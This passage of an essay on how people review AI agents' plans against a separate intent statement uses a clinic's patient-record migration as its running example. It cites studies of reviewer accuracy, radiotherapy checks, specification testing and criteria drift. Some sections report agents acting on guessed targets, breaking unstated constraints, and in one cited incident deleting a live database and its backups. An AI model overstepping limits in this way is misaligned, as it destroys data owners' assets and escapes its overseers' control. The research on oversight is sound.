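Under these rules, the clinic sends back the first version and approves the second once it includes the four actions. It would reject the job if the supplier said that the old database had to close for three hours and nobody could find another way to show the duty doctor her patients' allergies. The practice manager, rather than the reviewers, should then choose between postponing the move and changing a constraint that exists to protect patients.

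### How well do people review AI systems' plans?

No published study seems to have compared reviewers given an independent intent statement with reviewers given only the plan, or to have tried guide words on requirements. The closest experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), studied trust in flawed plans. In it, 248 people used an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the plans, of which three were good and three had flaws.

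The experiment split participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could step in while the agent carried it out. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. Depending on the group, 75% to 97% judged correctly for the good plans, but only 3% to 27% did for the flawed ones.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. He et al. counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, but the flawed credit-card plan still led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The clearest case of misplaced trust is a currency exchange in which the user wanted two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, 80% of one group and 89% of the other trusted it, although it never led to the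 correct result. However, spotting the flaw required knowing how the agent handled steps, which a tutorial had explained.

Editing helped a little with that plan, raising the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it also made good plans worse. For a task about setting an alarm, the groups that didn't edit got the right result 95% and 89% of the time, compared with 75% and 82% for the groups that did. People who edited plans had the request on the same screen, so having something to compare a plan with doesn't seem to be enough. But they had no procedure for comparing the two, and the experiment doesn't show whether tracing would have helped them. The participants were paid online workers with no real money or travel at stake, and GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

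A newer study, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people say more about what they want when an agent asks them than when it shows them a plan. In the study, 24 people did one spreadsheet task with an agent that planned first and a similar task with one that started work at once. With the planning agent, people stated 44% of their requirements in reply to its questions, and they answered 88 of its 99 questions. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and just two edited it directly.

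People preferred the planning agent, but the finished spreadsheets were much the same. The tasks, such as making a household budget, had no planted errors, so the study doesn't show how many faults people would have missed. It does support settling requirements before there is a plan. Similarly, one developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds code much easier to review if it started from the developer's own specification.

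Reviewers may also check an agent's results carefully but barely check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without a close look. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. These are self-reports from volunteers, and experienced users may know which actions are safe to approve without checking closely. But the pattern would be dangerous in the clinic, because someone who inspected only the new database wouldn't see that the old one was gone.

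### Radiotherapy sets its goals before judging a plan

Radiotherapy has the most relevant working practice. A radiotherapy plan determines how beams of radiation will reach a tumour, and software can now produce one automatically. The clinic sets the goals beforehand, including the dose the tumour must receive and the maximum for each nearby organ. Many organ limits have two versions, mandatory and optimal, which correspond to hard and soft constraints.

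In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice when a plan departs from such goals. Five medical physicists reviewed automatic plans for 20 prostate patients. For five of the patients, the researchers had deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the target, or both. The physicists had a written directive with the correct dose and margins, which were 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm elsewhere. The plans with wrong margins had 3 mm all round.

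The physicists did fairly well on the dose. Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, though the counts for the two halves of the study (four of the five physicists in the first half, three in the second) suggest a slightly lower rate. Nobody flagged a correct prescription as wrong.

The results for the margins were much worse. Two physicists never commented on them and missed every error. The other three caught every error but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the plans whose margins were right. Half of the plans had the margin labeled as standard or non-standard, but the labels made no difference. Measuring a margin by hand is difficult, and physicists who rebuilt it in different software got slightly different shapes.

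The faulty plans met their dose goals when Court and colleagues measured the dose on the plans' own targets, which were too small. For the prostate, 98% of the target had to receive at least 57 gray (the unit of radiation dose). The median plan delivered 59.0 gray on its own target, but only 56.2 gray on the target that the directive specified. Although the clinic had rightly set the required dose in advance, a reviewer could still have passed the plan by checking the dose on the plan's own target. The clinic's database comparison would fail in the same way if it used the old database after the deletions. Reviewers therefore need an independent source for both the wording of a requirement and everything it refers to.

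The study included only five physicists, all from one institution. The errors were in the instructions people had entered, which the software followed. A planner that misread a correct instruction might leave different signs.

A checklist can help reviewers catch more errors. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, planted errors in half of the automatic plans they gave reviewers. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. They always used the checklist in the second round, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a separate trial of 14 randomly assigned trainees, those without a checklist found 53% of the errors and those with one found 70%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

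The first checklist had 90 items, and most of the physicists found it too long. The researchers cut it to 18 for the trainees, keeping the items about likely failures of the planning software. This favours a short intent statement over an exhaustive one, though a list of known failures differs from a list of requirements. The checklist did little to help trainees find the error closest to a broken requirement, a mismatch between the dose to the target and the prescription. Only 17% of those with a checklist noticed it, and none of those without one did.

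The layout of the goals matters too. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, four trainee doctors checked the forms that tell the software what to plan and found 75% of the planted errors. After the researchers made the prescription easier to see, five other trainees found all of them. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that people can check a short, clear statement effectively before any plan exists.

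Many evaluations of radiotherapy software instead ask doctors whether they would accept a plan. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* calls this standard of "clinical acceptability" ill-defined. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, four doctors accepted 90–95% of the AI plans, but two of them almost never preferred the AI plans to plans made by people, while the other two often did.

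Written goals make such judgements easier to compare, but the result still depends on which goals a clinic chooses. *Novel in-house knowledge-based automated planning system for lung cancer* checked the same 96 AI plans against three sets of dose criteria. Of these plans, 89 met one set, 52 met another, and 42 met the hospital department's own criteria. A clinic that chose its criteria after seeing these results could make the software look excellent or poor.

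## What if the statement itself is incomplete or wrong?

The clinic's intent statement doesn't cover who may read the records once they arrive, so a plan could pass every check in the review and still breach confidentiality. For example, the old database might let receptionists see appointments but not the doctors' notes, and the plan might copy everything into a new database where any member of staff can open any record.

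A missing line is easy to add, but the omission raises a more general objection. If a plan needs to be checked against a separate statement of what it should achieve, that statement needs to be checked too, because the people who wrote it can make mistakes. Checking it would take a second statement, which would need a third, and so on. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) raises the same problem for software by asking "who tests the specifications?" and concludes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right.

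### Why the regress can stop with the owners

An intent statement doesn't need a further standard above it, as long as the people who own the goal can judge it more reliably than they can judge the plan. The statement is about a page long and describes outcomes in their own terms. The practice manager, for example, knows whether she wants to be able to go back to the old database until noon on Monday, even though she can't tell whether a script for copying 40,000 records is correct.

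An experiment with 15 professional developers supports this. It tested TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop. TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs and some example results, then asks the user whether each example is what they want. For a program that finds the elements two lists share, it might ask whether the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering "no" settles that the result shouldn't contain repeats, so the tool discards the programs that produce them. The developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. The tasks were short benchmark problems, so the gain may not carry over to a hospital's data. Still, it suggests that people judge concrete results much better than the code behind them.

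The reply is weaker when the statement is technical. Lahiri describes a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for the same problem of finding shared elements. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies both conditions. Automatic testing exposed the gap, and the corrected specification requires an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. The testing also found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the reviewers had missed.

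It also fails when owners don't know a fact that an entry depends on. The practice manager may mistakenly believe that the law requires eight years of retention. Owners can also easily miss omissions when they read the statement. She could agree with all seven entries in the clinic's statement and not notice that it leaves out the receptionists.

### Testing a statement with sample plans

A statement's authors can look for gaps by trying it on plans whose quality they already know. In a constructed example, the clinic collects ten sound plans and 20 faulty ones for moving patient records. Reviewers who haven't seen the labels check each plan against the statement, with these results:

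| Sample plans | Statement accepts | Statement rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 known to be sound | 9 | 1 |
| 20 known to be faulty | 4 | 16 |

The statement accepts nine of the ten sound plans, which is a measure of whether it leaves room for good plans. It rejects the tenth because that plan prints a list of allergies for the duty doctor, and a plan may touch only the two databases. This limit of authority is narrower than anyone intended, and the practice manager can decide whether to widen it.

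Checking the statement against 20 faulty plans tests whether it rules out bad plans. It rules out 16, and the other four all let receptionists read the doctors' notes. The clinic can now add a constraint that nobody may open a record in the new database that they couldn't open in the old one.

Both figures are necessary. A blank page accepts all ten sound plans, and a statement that forbids touching the old database probably rejects all 20 faulty ones. Keeping the figures separate also makes each mistake point to its repair, which is the reason *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives for scoring specifications in this way. (The terminology is a trap. Lahiri calls accepting good cases "soundness" and rejecting bad ones "completeness", whereas *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses "soundness" for rejecting bad ones.)

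The chance that an accepted plan is faulty also depends on how often the planner produces faulty plans, so it can't be calculated from these figures alone. If half of its plans are faulty, then of 100 plans, 45 of the 50 sound ones and 10 of the 50 faulty ones would be accepted, so 18% of the accepted plans would be faulty. If only one plan in ten is faulty, that share falls to about 2%. The samples are also small. Even if they were random, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 58% to 92% for the share of faulty plans rejected and from about 60% to 98% for the share of sound plans accepted.

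A bigger worry is that the samples aren't random. If the statement's author makes faulty plans by breaking its entries, the statement will get a perfect score and the author will learn nothing. Someone else should supply the faulty plans, preferably by taking them from moves that went wrong elsewhere or by damaging a sound plan in ways that real planners do, such as dropping a step or widening access. An AI system could produce many of these with little effort. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used language models to write equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each requirement, then counted the wrong specifications that the cases caught. People who know the job still have to label the clinic's samples, so the check relies on their judgment, but judging a plan that someone has already carried out is easier than imagining everything that could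 go wrong.

The method comes from research on whether language models can write specifications. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) used models to turn programmers' comments into conditions that a program's output must meet. They judged each condition by whether it held for correct code and whether it exposed faulty code. The conditions caught 64 real bugs from large Java projects, about one in eight of those tested, according to Lahiri. This was useful because an older tool had missed some of those bugs, but a condition can be true and still be too weak to catch most faults.

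*CodeSpecBench* (2026) is stricter and passes a specification only if it accepts every valid test and rejects every invalid one. The clinic's first statement would fail on both counts. This rule is sensible for comparing models but too harsh for deciding whether to use a statement, because it treats both errors alike. If the statement rejects a sound plan, the clinic has to give an explanation, but if it accepts a faulty one, patients' secrets could be exposed.

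Asking an AI system whether a statement looks right does not replace testing the statement on concrete cases. In *Verus-SpecGym*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that were known to be wrong. It accepted 49 of them, about a quarter, even though a concrete test case had exposed the error in each one.

### How much do written criteria leave out?

Software projects let us compare written criteria with what the owners accept. The written criteria are a project's automatic tests, and the owners are its maintainers, who decide which changes to include. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR then examined 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to use as it stood.

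Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests should have caught. METR estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work. So the tests measured something valuable, but they left out several things the projects require.

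In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them which changes came from an AI system. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. They objected to poor style, damage to other code and sometimes a failure to solve the problem at all.

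The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Part of what looks like an unwritten standard may therefore be disagreement between reviewers, which they would have to settle before anyone could write the standard into a statement. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt with no feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

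Tests can be too strict as well as too loose. OpenAI warns that tests written to check one change may reject other sound solutions, because their writers weren't trying to define a standard for every solution. A writer who bases an intent statement on one plan may likewise rule out other sound plans.

Adding the missing criterion may not be enough if the reviewers apply it loosely. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses AI judges that check medical notes against transcripts. If the criteria don't mention follow-up, a judge won't notice that the note has dropped an instruction about chest pain, however carefully the judge has been calibrated. But even judges told to check for completeness detected missing facts at a rate near chance, and they improved only partly when they checked each fact in the transcript separately. For the clinic, a list of 40,000 records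 to tick off would be a stronger criterion than "the record is complete". The paper also warns that criteria can narrow during drafting to whatever people can label reliably, which favours counts and deadlines over criteria such as confidentiality.

### What agents do when an instruction leaves something out

An incomplete statement does harm twice, since the planner works from it and the reviewers then judge the plan by it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured its effect on agents. They took 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory, and wrote one complete version of each and six versions with something unclear or missing. Five models tried them with four harnesses, a harness being the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The 20,160 runs produced these averages:

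| Instruction | Task completed | All constraints obeyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is usually easy to notice because the agent doesn't finish. A missing constraint is more dangerous. Agents missing a constraint finished about as often as those with complete instructions, but every finished task broke the unstated rule. A reviewer with the same incomplete instruction would find nothing wrong. This violation rate exaggerates the risk in ordinary work, since each task came with restricted tools that made a violation easy. Even so, agents given the constraints obeyed them almost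 every time, so writing them down clearly helps.

Relying on agents to ask about the gaps wouldn't solve this, because they seldom ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect exists. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had received the complete instruction. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

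Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar pattern in routine work on live software, such as deleting old files or rolling back an update. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 tasks, varying how clearly each one stated the action, the target and how far a mistake could spread. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", the figure fell to 8.6%. The agents mostly picked a plausible target and went ahead.

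They were also hardly more cautious when more was at stake, acting in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% where it would affect a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues ran the agents without human approval and used mostly smaller models, so the rates don't predict how often a reviewed plan would go wrong. But the researchers cite a reported incident in 2026 in which an agent working on a test system deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms relied on. The clinic's statement should therefore give databases their full names, because "the old database" is clear only if there is just one.

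### When reading a plan changes the standard

Even a carefully written statement will miss some requirements, because people discover some of what they want only when they see an attempt at it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this happening when nine professionals wrote criteria for an AI system's answers. In the main task, the system picked out well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. Participants could choose criteria before or after grading some answers, and either way many kept changing their criteria as they graded more. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The paper calls these changes *criteria drift*.

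Some participants added criteria when they met a kind of bad answer they hadn't expected, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the system produced. Two people first required every name in an answer to be a proper noun, but after seeing that the answers varied, they decided it was enough if most of the names were. This may have been a sensible correction to an overly strict rule, or the system's output may have lowered their standard, and the change looks the same in both cases.

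A study of nine people using one tool is weak evidence, and no later study seems to have repeated it directly, but several have found related effects. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected people's ratings of research ideas in two waves and found that their standards had shifted, so a system tuned to the first wave could seem to improve when it hadn't. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbots often confused or merged the criteria they had been given. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their conversations with AI systems, then rated them again about two days later. Some changed their ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe they had received. They had learned something by trying the answer, which is a better reason to change a standard than growing familiar with the answer.

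This creates a real conflict for anyone who wants a standard that doesn't come from the plan. If the clinic keeps its statement strictly independent, it loses every requirement that only a plan would have brought to mind. If it changes the statement whenever it likes, the plan can shape the standard that is supposed to judge it. The clinic could freeze the statement, revise it freely, or revise it on record, which means writing down each change with a reason that doesn't rest on the plan and getting the goal's owner to approve it. Two constructed cases show the difference:

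| Answer | A doctor reads the plan and objects that receptionists could open her notes | The plan would garble 12 old records, and the project team wants to raise the limit from 4 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the statement | The plan passes, and receptionists can read the notes | The plan fails |
| Revise freely | The clinic adds a rule, and the plan fails | The plan passes |
| Revise on record | The doctor cites her duty of confidentiality, the practice manager adds the rule, and the plan fails | The team's only reason is that this plan can't do better, so the practice manager refuses |

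Freezing the criteria makes sense in research. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that teams fix their criteria and lock an AI judge's settings before a test, because otherwise nobody can tell what the result measures. But a clinic is deciding whether to use a plan, and it would be strange to approve one that everyone knows will expose patients' notes just because nobody mentioned the notes on Wednesday.

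Revising the statement on record seems best for most plans. Reviewers can keep much of the benefit of freezing the statement by checking the plan against the original and recording the result before anyone proposes a change. To test whether a reason for a change depends on the plan, they can imagine that the planner had sent a completely different one. The doctor's duty of confidentiality would still be a reason, but "this plan garbles 12 records" would not. A reason can also come from a limit on what is possible. If the supplier shows that no method can read 12 of the old records, that is a fact about the database, and the practice manager may have to accept it.

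*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guidelines for using language models as judges, similarly says that people who propose new criteria should explain how they validated them. The clinic could do this by checking its sample plans against the statement again after each change. That would show, for example, whether a new confidentiality rule rejects the four faulty plans that had got through without rejecting any additional sound plans. Reviewers could also include one old sample without identifying it as old. If their verdict on it has changed but its text and the relevant entries haven't, they are interpreting the statement differently than before.

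The procedure can fail because people are good at finding respectable reasons for what they already want, and the practice manager may be as eager as anyone to finish by Monday. Changes that let a failing plan pass deserve more suspicion than changes that make a passing plan fail, though someone who dislikes a plan can also invent a rule to make it fail. When the stakes are high, any loosening of the statement could require approval from someone with no stake in the deadline. No study appears to have compared the three answers, so the case for revising on record rests on reasoning about examples like these.

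### Partial checks when no one can write a full statement

Sometimes the owners can't say what a good outcome is, even after seeing several plans. Software testers who face the oracle problem can still check whether the answers to related questions fit together, as with the rule that twice as much colorant needs twice as much powder A. A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*, and *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing learned behaviour, defines it in roughly this form:

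rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(f(x), f(y))

If two inputs x and y are related by rᵢ, the program's outputs f(x) and f(y) must be related by rₒ.

For an AI planner, f is the planner and the inputs are requests. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) pairs task descriptions that should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, and ignores differences in the steps. The clinic could reword its request and check whether the new plan leaves the same records in the new database. It could also request the same move with two extra hours, which shouldn't lead to a plan that keeps fewer records. If the planner deletes old records only when it has less time, it is treating deletion as a way to save time, and the clinic needs to state whether keeping records matters more than finishing sooner.

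A planner can satisfy such relations and still be wrong, like the powder program with the wrong ratio. A planner that always deletes old records will delete them in every version. Two different plans may also both be acceptable, so a broken relation doesn't prove there is a fault.

Comparing rival plans also shows reviewers which questions to ask the owners. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One program keeps a single 2 and returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while another removes both and returns [1, 3, 4]. TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and prompts the user about them. If one plan for the clinic merges records that share a name and date of birth and another keeps them separate, the reviewers should ask a doctor which she wants.

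Comparing rival plans can't expose a mistake they all share, and planners built on similar models probably make many of the same mistakes. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) similarly argues that agreement among AI agents has to be judged against the requirements. Producing enough rival plans also becomes harder as tasks grow, as Lahiri says of large programs.

The reviewers can also list everything the plan will change, cross out whatever the statement covers, and ask the people affected about the rest. For the clinic, the remaining items might be that receptionists can open doctors' notes, that patients' old reference numbers stop working, and that the screens look different. Each item can be turned into a short question that somebody can answer without reading the plan. The reviewers should ask these questions one at a time. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions,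 found that the most common fault in the agents' questions was combining several into one.

This check misses effects that nobody predicts, such as text messages that the new database sends automatically. People may also approve a change and regret it once they work with it, much as the participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* changed their ratings after trying what an AI system had suggested. This is another reason for the clinic to keep its reversal entry, which lets it go back if the receptionists find at 09:00 on Monday that they can't look up a patient who has only an old reference number.
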